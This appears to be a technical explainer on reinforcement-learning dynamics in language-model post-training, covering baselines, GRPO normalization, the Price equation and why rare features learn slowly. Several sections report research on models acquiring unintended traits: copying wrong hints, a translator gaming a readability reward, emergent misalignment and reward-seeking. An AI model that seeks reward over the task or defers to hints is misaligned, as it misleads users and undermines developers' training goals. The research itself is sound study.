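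More accurate value estimates cannot provide a learning signal when all the rewards are the same. Prakash and Buvanesh tested VinePPO, which estimates the value at each step by sampling continuations instead of training a value model. On a path-finding task that the starting model never solved, every continuation also failed, so every estimate was zero and no step received any credit. VinePPO learned no more than a method that simply used the group mean as its baseline, and each iteration took about five times as long.

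### When the bonus depends on the prompt

The methods differ more clearly when a feature appears in every response to some prompts and in no response to others. Suppose prompt X asks for help with code and every response ends with the offer, while prompt Y asks for a poem and no response does. Both prompts have the same number of responses, so the bonus raises the batch mean by 0.25.

| Method | Left of the bonus on X | Left of the bonus on Y |
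| --- | --- | --- |
| No baseline | +0.5 | 0 |
| Batch mean | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Group mean or RLOO | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with an accurate value model | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the batch mean does not reinforce the offer on average, even though responses that make the offer have higher advantages than those that don't. Every response to X makes the offer, and no response to Y does. The $+0.25$ is constant for prompt X and the $-0.25$ is constant for prompt Y, so each contributes zero gradient on average, by the same proof as before. The policy also cannot shift the mix from poems to coding questions, because it does not choose the prompts.

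The constants do add noise. To calculate how much, suppose the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 1, as in the running example, and an average of zero on both prompts. If the rest of the reward is unrelated to the log-probability gradients, the variance of the update is proportional to the average squared advantage. The next table scales this variance so that it equals 1 for a perfect baseline, which is the true average reward on each prompt.

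| Bonus on X | No baseline | Batch mean | RLOO, groups of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 7.25 | 1.14 |

RLOO never reaches 1 because its baseline averages only seven noisy rewards, which raises the variance by a seventh. With a bonus of 0.5, the batch mean is slightly less noisy than RLOO because it averages far more rewards and the two prompts differ little. With a bonus of 5, it is more than six times as noisy. For groups of eight, the two methods are equally noisy when a prompt's average reward typically lies about 0.38 standard deviations from the batch mean. A plain group mean does as well as RLOO because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

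Real prompts often differ by more than that, because some are harder. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, lists REINFORCE++ among the methods that subtract the batch mean and divide by the batch standard deviation. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) tried this when training a model to expand search queries and documents. Differences in query difficulty dominated the advantages, and the model barely improved. In one type of search, it did worse than Qwen2.5-7B used directly. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the group standard deviation worked best.

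Dividing each response's contribution by its length, a common implementation choice, can also make the leftover constants push the policy in a consistent direction. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them do this. The multiplier then depends on the response, so a constant advantage no longer cancels. An extra $+0.25$ on every response to X would count four times as much for a 100-token response as for a 400-token one, and the policy would drift towards shorter responses. The $-0.25$ on Y would push it towards longer ones. Subtracting a group mean avoids this for the shared bonus, because it removes the bonus before the division.

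### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division has no effect on a bonus that every response earns, but it changes the size of the signal from a feature that varies. Suppose a share $p$ of the responses to a prompt make the offer, and the rest of the reward, $\varepsilon$, has a standard deviation of $\sigma_\varepsilon$ and is unrelated to the offer. In a large group, the average advantage of responses with the offer exceeds that of responses without it by

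$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \delta^2 p(1-p)}}$$

Without the division, the gap is just $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $p = 0.5$, the numbers are:

| Standard deviation of the rest | Gap without division | Gap with division | Offer's share of the reward variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.7% |

The reward model is equally sensitive to the offer in every row, but the offer becomes a small part of the normalized advantage when responses differ greatly in other ways.

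*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for rewards with several components. In a large group with uncorrelated components, the correlation between one component and the GRPO advantage equals that component's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For the offer, the correlation is 0.24 in the middle row of the table and 0.08 in the bottom row. A component that varies a lot therefore dominates the advantage, whether or not the designers considered it important.

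Ichihara and colleagues tested this by training models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. Training a small Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words, and in one example it replied in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

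The division is only partly responsible. Dividing every advantage in a group by the same number cannot change any component's share of the signal within that group. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that drops the division, also traded accuracy for readability on the Llama model, though less sharply, with scores of 0.63 and 0.77. For a single prompt, the offer's effect relative to the noise is the same with or without the division. As other rewards vary more, the division shrinks the offer's effect, while without it the effect stays the same and the noise grows.

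The division does change how much each prompt counts relative to the others. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After division, both have advantages of about $-1.22$, 0 and $+1.22$, although the differences in the first group are ten times as large. A small quirk in a reward model can therefore matter a great deal. If eight responses are equally good and four of them make the offer, a bonus of 0.01 for the offer produces the same GRPO advantages, $+1$ and $-1$, as a bonus of 5.

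With correct-or-incorrect rewards, groups from very easy and very hard problems, where nearly all the rewards agree, gain weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes an earlier result that, clipping aside, GRPO does what RLOO would do if the goal were to raise $2\arcsin\sqrt{q}$, where $q$ is the model's success rate on a problem. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so an improvement at a success rate of 99% counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this reweighting because, as *SeeUPO* (2026) points out, the divisor is the same for every prompt.

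Experiments differ on how much this matters. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* found that dropping the group division led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. *Magistral* (2025) compared normalization by group, normalization over part of a batch and no normalization, and found no significant difference in performance or growth in response length.

*GDPO* (2026), by Liu, Dong and colleagues, reports a case where dropping the division did harm. They trained a small model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between $-3$ and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, the model used the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division, it did so 0% of the time, although its correctness reward was higher at the end of training. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. Another possible factor is that groups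 where only the format varied had smaller advantages than groups where correctness varied, a difference the division would have evened out.

Liu and colleagues and Ichihara and colleagues both propose normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results as a remedy. A format reward that is 1 for every response still contributes nothing, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that a small constant in the denominator keeps the calculation stable when this happens. But separate normalization makes a reward that varies only slightly count as much as one that varies a lot. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) considers this useful for safety violations, which might otherwise have little influence on the update.

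Reward components can be normalized separately only if they are scored separately. When a reward model favors closing offers, the 0.5 for the offer is already included in its single score for the whole response, so the training program can't scale that part separately.

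## What decides whether a feature that varies becomes more common?

When some responses have a feature and others lack it, an update can change how common the feature is. In the running example, half of the responses end with an offer of further help, and the reward model adds 0.5 for it, which pushes the policy towards making the offer. But the optimizer changes the probabilities of whole responses, so the result also depends on what else the responses with the offer contain.

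### The covariance rule

Take one prompt $x$, and let $f(y)$ be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's frequency after $t$ updates is the average of $f$ over responses from the current policy, $p_t = \mathbb{E}_t[f]$. Now let $w(y)$ be the factor by which the next update multiplies a response's probability:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

A response whose probability goes from 2% to 3% has $w = 1.5$. Since each new probability is the old one times $w$, the new frequency is

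$$p_{t+1} = \sum_y \pi_t(y \mid x)\, w(y)\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_t[w f]$$

The new probabilities must also sum to one, so the average of $w$ under the old policy is exactly 1. This allows an extra factor of $\mathbb{E}_t[w]$ in the second term of the difference:

$$p_{t+1} - p_t = \mathbb{E}_t[wf] - \mathbb{E}_t[w]\,\mathbb{E}_t[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(w, f)$$

The change in a feature's frequency exactly equals the covariance, over responses, between having the feature and the factor $w$. This equation has no terms for rewards, advantages or learning rates, and it holds for PPO, GRPO and even random parameter changes, provided the update never gives probability to a response that had none before. A model that samples from its full vocabulary meets this condition because every token always has some probability.

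For a yes-or-no feature, the covariance splits into two parts. If $\bar w_1$ is the average factor for responses with the feature and $\bar w_0$ the average for those without it, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, f) = p(1-p)\,(\bar w_1 - \bar w_0)$$

A feature becomes more common if the update favours responses that have it over responses that don't, which makes the bracketed term positive. The change is scaled by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of responses with the feature. This multiplier is 0.25 when half of the responses have the feature and about 0.01 when 1% or 99% do, which is one reason rare features give a weak signal.

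The covariance is zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, because $f$ is then the same for every response. Moving probability among those responses cannot change how often the feature appears.

With many prompts, the overall change is the average of the covariances within each prompt. Differences between prompts contribute nothing, as in the earlier case of coding questions and poems, because $w$ averages 1 on each prompt.

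### Selection and transmission

Biologists have used this rule for decades. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection, and the full version, now called the Price equation, has a second term:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\, \Delta z]$$

Here $z$ is any measurable trait, $\bar z$ its average in the population, and $w$ an individual's relative fitness, the factor by which its type grows or shrinks. The covariance is the selection term. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the trait itself, as when the offspring of tall parents are shorter than their parents. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives both terms by rearranging the definition of a change in an average, and applies the same decomposition to many learning algorithms, including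 stochastic gradient descent.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply the equation to language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Each pair of a prompt and a response counts as an individual, and the policy's probabilities describe the population. The transmission term is zero for any feature that a fixed rule can identify from the text alone, because the feature doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote the text. For example, an update can change the probability of a response that flatters the user, but the response still flatters the user.

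Transmission matters when a feature's measured value can change while the text stays the same. If a developer uses a language model to detect flattery and replaces it halfway through training, the measured frequency may jump although the policy hasn't changed. The same can happen with a feature of the model's internal activations. If an internal signal for confidence has a strength of 2.0 on a response before an update and 2.3 on the same response afterwards, the average strength can rise even if every response keeps its old probability.

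### Features that come along with others

To connect the covariance rule to rewards, one needs to know how an update sets $w$. A simple idealization is

$$w(y) = 1 + \eta A(y)$$

where $A$ is the advantage, measured against the policy's true average reward, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Biologists call this the replicator form, in which each type grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some policy-gradient dynamics take this form. In a language model it is only a rough guide, because all responses share the same parameters and changing one changes others. Under this idealization,

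$$\Delta p = \eta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar R_1 - \bar R_0)$$

where $\bar R_1$ and $\bar R_0$ are the average rewards of responses with and without the feature. In the running example, the reward gap is the sensitivity $\delta$ plus any difference in the rest of the reward:

$$\bar R_1 - \bar R_0 = \delta + (\bar\varepsilon_1 - \bar\varepsilon_0)$$

The running example assumed that the rest of the reward was unrelated to the offer, so the comparison of averages gave only $\delta$. Without that assumption, the comparison can differ greatly from $\delta$, which is why Reber and colleagues rejected it as a way to measure what a reward model responds to. But the comparison of averages, rather than $\delta$, determines the direction of training, at least in this simple setting.

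A feature with a sensitivity of zero can therefore become more common. Suppose an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the closing offer does not affect the score. The policy has six equally likely responses to a prompt, and $\eta$ is 0.1.

| Response | Ends with the offer? | Reward | Advantage | Factor $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 1 | +0.5 | 1.05 |
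| 2 | yes | 1 | +0.5 | 1.05 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| 4 | no | 1 | +0.5 | 1.05 |
| 5 | no | 0 | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| 6 | no | 0 | −0.5 | 0.95 |

The average factor is 1.017 for responses with the offer and 0.983 for those without it. One update raises the offer's frequency from 50% to 50.8%, only because two of the three correct answers happen to include it.

Repeating this update raises the offer's frequency only to two thirds. The update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the offer's share among correct answers stays at two thirds. Once the policy gives only correct answers, every response earns 1 and the update no longer changes the frequency. If the offer also earned a small bonus, it would keep becoming more common.

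A feature that earns a bonus can still become less common. Here the reward model adds 0.5 for the offer, but the policy tends to make the offer when its answer is weak. The four responses are equally likely, and $\eta$ is again 0.1.

| Response | Ends with the offer? | Rest of the reward | Reward | Advantage | Factor $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.925 |
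| 2 | yes | 1 | 1.5 | +0.25 | 1.025 |
| 3 | no | 1 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 0.975 |
| 4 | no | 2 | 2.0 | +0.75 | 1.075 |

Deleting the offer from response 2 would lower its reward by half a point, so the sensitivity is still $+0.5$. But the responses with the offer are one point worse in other ways, so overall they score half a point lower than the responses without it. As a result, the offer's frequency falls from 50% to 48.75%.

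This decline may be temporary. If the policy can also write response 4 with an offer at the end, that version would earn 2.5. It might be too rare at first to affect the average, but its probability would grow faster than any other response's, and offers would eventually become more common again.

Soubki and colleagues call a feature a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common even though the reward does not explicitly target it. They compare hitchhikers to traits that appeared in the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

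### A simulation with a known association

Soubki and colleagues began with a policy small enough that they could calculate everything exactly. It is a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each, all equally likely at the start. Every response has a hidden quality, drawn from a bell curve, and higher-quality responses are more likely to earn a reward of 1 instead of 0. Each response also either has or lacks a trait that is not used to compute the reward.

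The experimenters controlled how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. They then ran 2,000 GRPO updates, each using eight responses to each of 64 prompts. The rewards were the same in every condition. The trait became more common when it correlated with high quality and less common when it correlated with low quality.

Adding up the covariances from all the updates reproduced the trait's course exactly, as it had to, because the covariance rule is an identity and the simulation computed every term in full. A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so the covariance has to be estimated from a sample. When the simulation used 64 or more sampled responses per update, the accumulated estimate ended within 0.0052 of the true change, while smaller samples were off by as much as 0.0244.

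### Learning to follow wrong hints

The second experiment used multiple-choice arithmetic questions and a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A typical question asked for $(36+22)\times 6$ and gave four options. The prompt also included a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested D. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, whether or not the answer matched the hint.

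Soubki and colleagues varied how often the training hints were correct, from 10% to 90%, and added a condition with no hints. Each run had 100 updates with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. They ran every condition three times, and within each repetition all conditions used the same underlying questions.

To measure the effect of hints, they gave each model 512 other questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. Suppose a model picks a certain wrong option 40% of the time when the hint suggests it, and 10% of the time when the hint suggests another wrong option. The hint's effect is the difference, 0.3. A model that always answers B scores 0, and one that always copies the hint scores 1.

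The experimenters drew incorrect hints evenly from the three wrong options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time points to each of the four options equally often and carries no information about which is correct. The table shows how much reward a model that cannot do the arithmetic would get on average by copying the hint or by picking one of the other options.

| Training hints correct | Average reward for copying | Average reward for another option | Effect of wrong hints after training |
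| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | near zero |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | near zero |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | almost total |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | almost total |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | almost total |
| No hints | – | – | near zero |

In the three conditions where hints were correct at least half the time, models ended up following almost every wrong hint. When hints were correct 10% of the time, a model could have gained a little by avoiding the hinted option, but the measured effect of the hints still ended near zero.

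The result at 50% probably depends on how weak the model is. Its responses were limited to 16 tokens, enough for a letter and the required tags but not for written working. A model that could solve 80% of these problems without written working would get more reward by solving them than by copying hints that are right half the time, so training might have pushed it away from copying.

Copying a mostly correct hint also differs slightly from floppy ears, because it produces correct answers, whereas floppy ears don't make a fox tame. Soubki and colleagues' definition of a hitchhiker covers both, but the difference affects how far a feature can spread. The closing offer in the first worked table stopped at two thirds because it accompanied correct answers without producing them. Copying did produce them, so it could become almost universal.

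The experiment also shows why the covariance rule uses $w$ and not the reward. Every hint in the test was wrong, so copying it would always have earned a reward of 0, and the covariance between reward and copying on those questions would have predicted a decline in copying. Copying rose because the models had learned to do it on other questions, where it was rewarded, and the resulting parameter changes also affected their answers to the test questions. The copying also generalized to new phrasings, since the test hints were worded differently from the training hints.

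For each update, Soubki and colleagues sampled responses from the model before the update and recomputed their probabilities with the model after it. They used these probabilities to calculate $w$ for each response, and then the covariance. Averaged over the three runs, the total over 100 updates came within 0.033 of the directly measured change in every condition. As in the simulation, the rule could not have failed, so the agreement confirms that a modest sample is enough to apply it to a real model.

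Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as one possible cause of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated ways. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it directly, because copying wrong hints is a much narrower change than emergent misalignment.

### Features inside the model

The third experiment followed features of the model's internal activations. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, again rewarding only correct final answers. They measured the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features (here 32,768), only a few of which are active at once. They scored each response on a feature by taking the feature's highest activation across the response's tokens.

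They tracked 15 features: the five with the strongest positive correlation with correctness before training, the five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with almost none. To keep the transmission term at zero, they measured the features at layer 12 and trained only the layers after it. The same text therefore always produced the same score, so the average could change only if the model wrote different responses.

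Over 20 updates, features that went with correct answers generally became stronger, and those that went with wrong answers became weaker. Nearly all of this happened in the first three to five updates, although the share of correct answers rose for longer, from 16% early in training to 63% at the end. The covariance estimated for each update correlated at 0.98 with the change measured on separate responses. The regression slope was 1.02, so the estimates were about the right size and had the right sign.

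Soubki and colleagues repeated the experiment while training all of the model's layers, as real training usually does. The average size of the transmission term was then 55% of the average observed change for the five features that had been associated with correct answers, but only 2% for the five that had been associated with wrong answers.

Selection and transmission can change a feature's average level in opposite directions. Over the first three updates, one feature's average fell by about 0.05. Selection raised it by about 0.10 because the model wrote more of the kind of response in which the feature was strong, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15 because the same text now produced a weaker activation. From the average alone, one would wrongly conclude that training selected against the feature.

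The model changed so much in the first three updates that a few responses had very large values of $w$ and dominated the estimate. A sample of 512 responses therefore gave only as much information as about 6 to 12 evenly weighted ones. To check these figures, Soubki and colleagues drew fresh responses from the models before and after the three updates and measured selection and transmission without using $w$. Selection was again positive and transmission negative in all three runs.

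### Accounting and forecasting

Soubki and colleagues say that the Price equation accounts for changes that have already happened and does not forecast the course of training. This is because $w$ is defined by comparing the policy after an update with the policy before it, so it can't be measured until the update has been made. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* makes the same point about the equation in general, calling it an accounting correspondence and not an independent law of evolution.

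A forecast would also need a rule for how the policy and the features will develop. An obvious candidate is each feature's correlation with reward before training. In the third experiment, this correlation usually predicted the direction of a feature's change, but it was much less reliable for the size. The five positive features all started with correlations of 0.25 to 0.27. In one run of the version that trained all layers, selection over the first three updates raised one of them by 0.10 and another by 0.43. Part of that difference arose because some features have larger activations than others. But in the same run, selection also lowered a control feature by 0.14, although its correlation with reward had been almost exactly zero.

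Associations also change during training. In the first worked table, the offer spreads only while wrong answers remain, and in the second, its early decline may later reverse. Measuring the covariance only at the start would miss both changes. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted features throughout training instead of only testing the finished model.

Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that has the unwanted feature. To make the feature decline, the penalty must be larger than the gap in average reward between responses with the feature and those without it. In the first worked table, responses with the offer average 0.67 and those without it 0.33, so any penalty above 0.33 would make the offer decline. A smaller penalty would only slow its spread at first. Later, when nearly all answers are correct, even a small penalty would make the offer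 decline, as long as some responses still lack it.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

The Price equation gives the total effect of selection on a feature but not the reasons for it. Two features can have the same covariance, one because it helps the model earn reward and the other because it happens to accompany something that does. Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework from Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), is meant to quantify how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij led the work, with co-authors at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They are mainly interested in misaligned traits, since a developer who knows which pressure is producing one can try to remove the cause. Apollo Research reports that it verified the framework empirically across different reinforcement-learning set-ups and models.

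The variety of training tasks may be one factor. *Physics of RL*, a post built around a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn reward and then does that, whatever the task.

The covariance rule suggests why variety of tasks would matter. If all 1,024 responses in a batch come from one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task and a general strategy that works everywhere can both gain from every response. If the batch instead covers eight kinds of task equally, the trick can gain from only 128 responses, while the general strategy can still gain from all 1,024. Each of the other tasks may have its own trick, but those are different features, and each can gain only from its own 128 responses.

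Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had earlier described a related idea in words, called the behavioral selection model. In this model, training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes it to be selected, but the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with. A strategy that is useful on every task can still lose to a simple trick if the model almost never tries the strategy.

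*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine the trade-off between the starting probability of reward-seeking and the diversity of training. More diverse training can make up for a lower starting probability, so that reward-seeking still dominates at the end. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by roughly the same factor each time.

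All of this assumes that what a model learns on one task carries over to others, as a comment on *Physics of RL* states. If reward-seeking on coding tasks and reward-seeking on mathematics problems changed separate parts of the model, each would receive reinforcement only from its own share of the batch, as the tricks do. The comment adds that strategies may improve at different rates. A model that reasons explicitly about reward might do badly at first but find effective methods sooner, so the strategy's early advantage could understate how far it will eventually spread.

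## Why is the signal from a rare feature weak and noisy?

Under the covariance rule, the change in a feature's frequency $p$ is scaled by $p(1-p)$, and ordinary policy-gradient training applies this factor a second time. A closing offer that appears in 1% of responses therefore spreads about 640 times more slowly, in percentage points per step, than one that appears in half of them. The few responses that contain the offer also differ in many other ways, so a single batch gives an unreliable estimate of the offer's effect on reward.

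### Two factors of p(1 − p)

Suppose a single logit $\theta$ sets how often the policy makes the offer, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$ for a response with the offer and $-p$ for one without it. The offer adds $\delta p$ to the average reward, so, leaving out the rest of the reward, the two advantages are $\delta(1-p)$ and $-\delta p$. The expected gradient is

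$$p \cdot \delta(1-p)(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot(-\delta p)(-p) = \delta\, p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.01$, each response with the offer has a large advantage and a large gradient, but there are few of them. The other 99% each contribute almost nothing to the gradient, because the policy already omits the offer almost every time.

A change in the logit must then turn into a change in frequency. The slope of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is again $p(1-p)$, so a step with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

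$$\Delta p \approx \alpha\, \delta\, [p(1-p)]^2$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this squared factor for a policy that gives either a good or a bad answer. The probability $p$ changes fastest at $p = 0.5$ and slowly near 0 and 1. In the covariance rule, the second factor is inside the gap between $\bar w_1$ and $\bar w_0$, and that gap shrinks when the feature is rare.

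The formula is symmetric, so the signal is as weak when 99% of responses make the offer as when 1% do. At 99%, responses without the offer are the rare ones, so penalizing a near-universal habit gives as weak a signal as rewarding a rare one. The symmetry also slows the end of successful training. Once most responses make a rewarded offer, the share without it shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

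### Take-off times

The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move. An alternative, the natural gradient, measures it by how much the policy's probabilities change. For one logit, this means dividing the gradient by $p(1-p)$, which leaves $\delta$. The frequency then changes by

$$\Delta p \approx \alpha\, \delta\, p(1-p)$$

with the factor appearing once. This is the replicator form from the previous section, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) both show. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies the same update with the multiplicative-weights method, which multiplies each option's probability by an exponential of its advantage.

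The difference matters most for a feature that starts out rare. When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1, and the two rules become $dp/dt = \alpha\delta p^2$ and $dp/dt = \alpha\delta p$. Solving them gives the time to grow from $p_0$ to $p$:

$$t_{\text{ordinary}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\delta}\left(\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{p}\right), \qquad t_{\text{natural}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\delta}\ln\frac{p}{p_0}$$

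The first is roughly proportional to $1/p_0$ and the second to $\ln(1/p_0)$. The table gives the expected number of steps to reach 50%, calculated from the full formulas, with each learning rate set so that one step raises the probability of an offer from 50% to 51%.

| Starting frequency | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 83 | 55 |
| 1% | 676 | 115 |
| 0.1% | 6,330 | 173 |
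| 0.01% | 62,600 | 230 |

With the natural gradient, each tenfold drop in the starting frequency adds about 58 steps. With the ordinary gradient, each tenfold drop multiplies the number of steps by about ten once the starting frequency is low enough, and most of those steps pass while the offer is still rare. Raising the frequency from 0.1% to 0.2% takes half of the 6,330 steps. A 1,000-step run that started at 0.1% would end at about 0.12%, and anyone comparing the model before and after would probably conclude that the reward for the offer had no effect.

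PPO and GRPO normally use ordinary gradients. Rad and colleagues show that penalizing each step's KL divergence from the policy just before that step gives natural-gradient dynamics, but the usual KL penalty measures divergence from a fixed reference model. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. If one parameter controlled only the offer, this would partly offset the weak signal, but each parameter in a language model affects many features. The squared factor therefore describes real training only approximately. Rad and colleagues' experiments tested a different prediction, about faulty checkers.

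Results from a real model give some evidence that rare successes lead to slow learning. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) revisited mathematics problems that earlier work had called unlearnable because a model occasionally solved them but hardly improved. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO, and its reward on these problems did rise, by 0.042 per 100 steps. This was about a third of the rate on a group labelled learnable, where reward rose by 0.112 per 100 steps. On an easy group, it rose by 0.380.

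### Competition from more common responses

With more than two options, a policy can also learn a rare option more slowly than a more common one that is nearly as good. If each option has its own logit, that logit changes at a rate equal to the option's probability times its advantage. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) simulates three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. At the start, the second option's logit rises more than four times as fast as the best option's. The policy moves toward a suboptimal option and takes over 7,000 iterations to escape, even though every gradient is exact.

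Mei and Osband propose weighting each term by how surprising and how good the option is. In an idealized version, they bound the escape time by a logarithm of the ratio between the dominant option's probability and the best option's, divided by the total probability of all options except the dominant one. For a yes-or-no choice like the offer, that total is $p$, so the $1/p$ remains.

Training can also favor a common option over a rare one that earns the same reward. Suppose 30% of responses are correct and omit the offer, 10% are correct and include it, and the rest are wrong. Both correct kinds have the same advantage, but the first kind's logit rises three times as fast. The ordinary gradient therefore widens their three-to-one ratio, which the natural gradient would preserve. Rad and colleagues find that in this idealized setting the most probable of several correct answers eventually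 takes over. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* applies the idea to traits that the reward ignores. For example, a model may seem happy or distressed while completing a coding task, and training can make whichever manner is more common at the start even more common.

### Groups that contain both kinds of response

All of these calculations use the exact expected gradient, but real training has to estimate it from a batch. To learn about the offer from one group, the group must contain responses with it and responses without it. If each of $G$ responses makes the offer independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a mixed group is

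$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the responses make the offer and that none do. *Where Groups Split* (2026) proves the corresponding result for correct and incorrect answers and shows that it holds for any advantage that subtracts the group mean, whether or not it also divides by the standard deviation as GRPO does. For groups of eight, the chance of getting both kinds of response is at least 83.2% when $p$ is between 20% and 80%, the range that *DRIFT* (2026) defines as medium difficulty. It falls to 57% when $p$ is 10%, and for a very rare feature it is close to $Gp$.

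With right-or-wrong rewards, a group of sampled answers gives no signal when all of them get the same reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates how often this would happen on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each one. It would happen in 44% of groups of eight, and still in 17% of groups of 64. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a case in which 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training.

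A reward model usually gives every response a different score, so a group without any offers can still train the policy on other features. But it contributes nothing to the estimate of how much an offer changes the reward.

### Signal and noise in one batch

In the running example, the rest of the reward, $\varepsilon$, has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$. It enters each response's contribution to the logit gradient multiplied by $1-p$ or $-p$, which gives noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Averaging over $N$ responses divides the noise by $\sqrt{N}$. The signal-to-noise ratio of the batch estimate is then

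$$\frac{\delta\, p(1-p)}{\sigma\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}} = \frac{\delta\sqrt{N p(1-p)}}{\sigma}$$

As a feature gets rarer, the signal shrinks in proportion to $p$ but the noise shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{p}$. The formula assumes that one logit controls the offer on every prompt and that $p is the same for all prompts. If the 1% came from one prompt in a hundred, where every response included the offer, there would be no signal.

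The table uses $\delta = 0.5$ and the usual batch of 1,024 responses in groups of eight.

| Frequency of the offer | Responses with the offer | Groups with both kinds | Signal-to-noise ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 512 | 99% | 8 |
| 1% | 10 | 7.7% | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.8% | 0.5 |

Subtracting the group mean lowers each signal-to-noise ratio by about 6%, because it multiplies the signal by $1-1/G$ but the noise by only $\sqrt{1-1/G}$. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives these factors for individual advantages. It also converts a signal-to-noise ratio into the probability that an advantage has the right sign, and a similar calculation works for a whole batch.

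When 50% of responses contain the offer, practically every step moves the offer's logit in the right direction. At 1%, about one step in fourteen moves it in the wrong direction, because the ten or so responses with the offer happened to be worse in other respects. At 0.1%, about 36 steps in 100 have no offers in the batch and leave the logit unchanged, 46 make the offer more likely, and 18 make it less likely.

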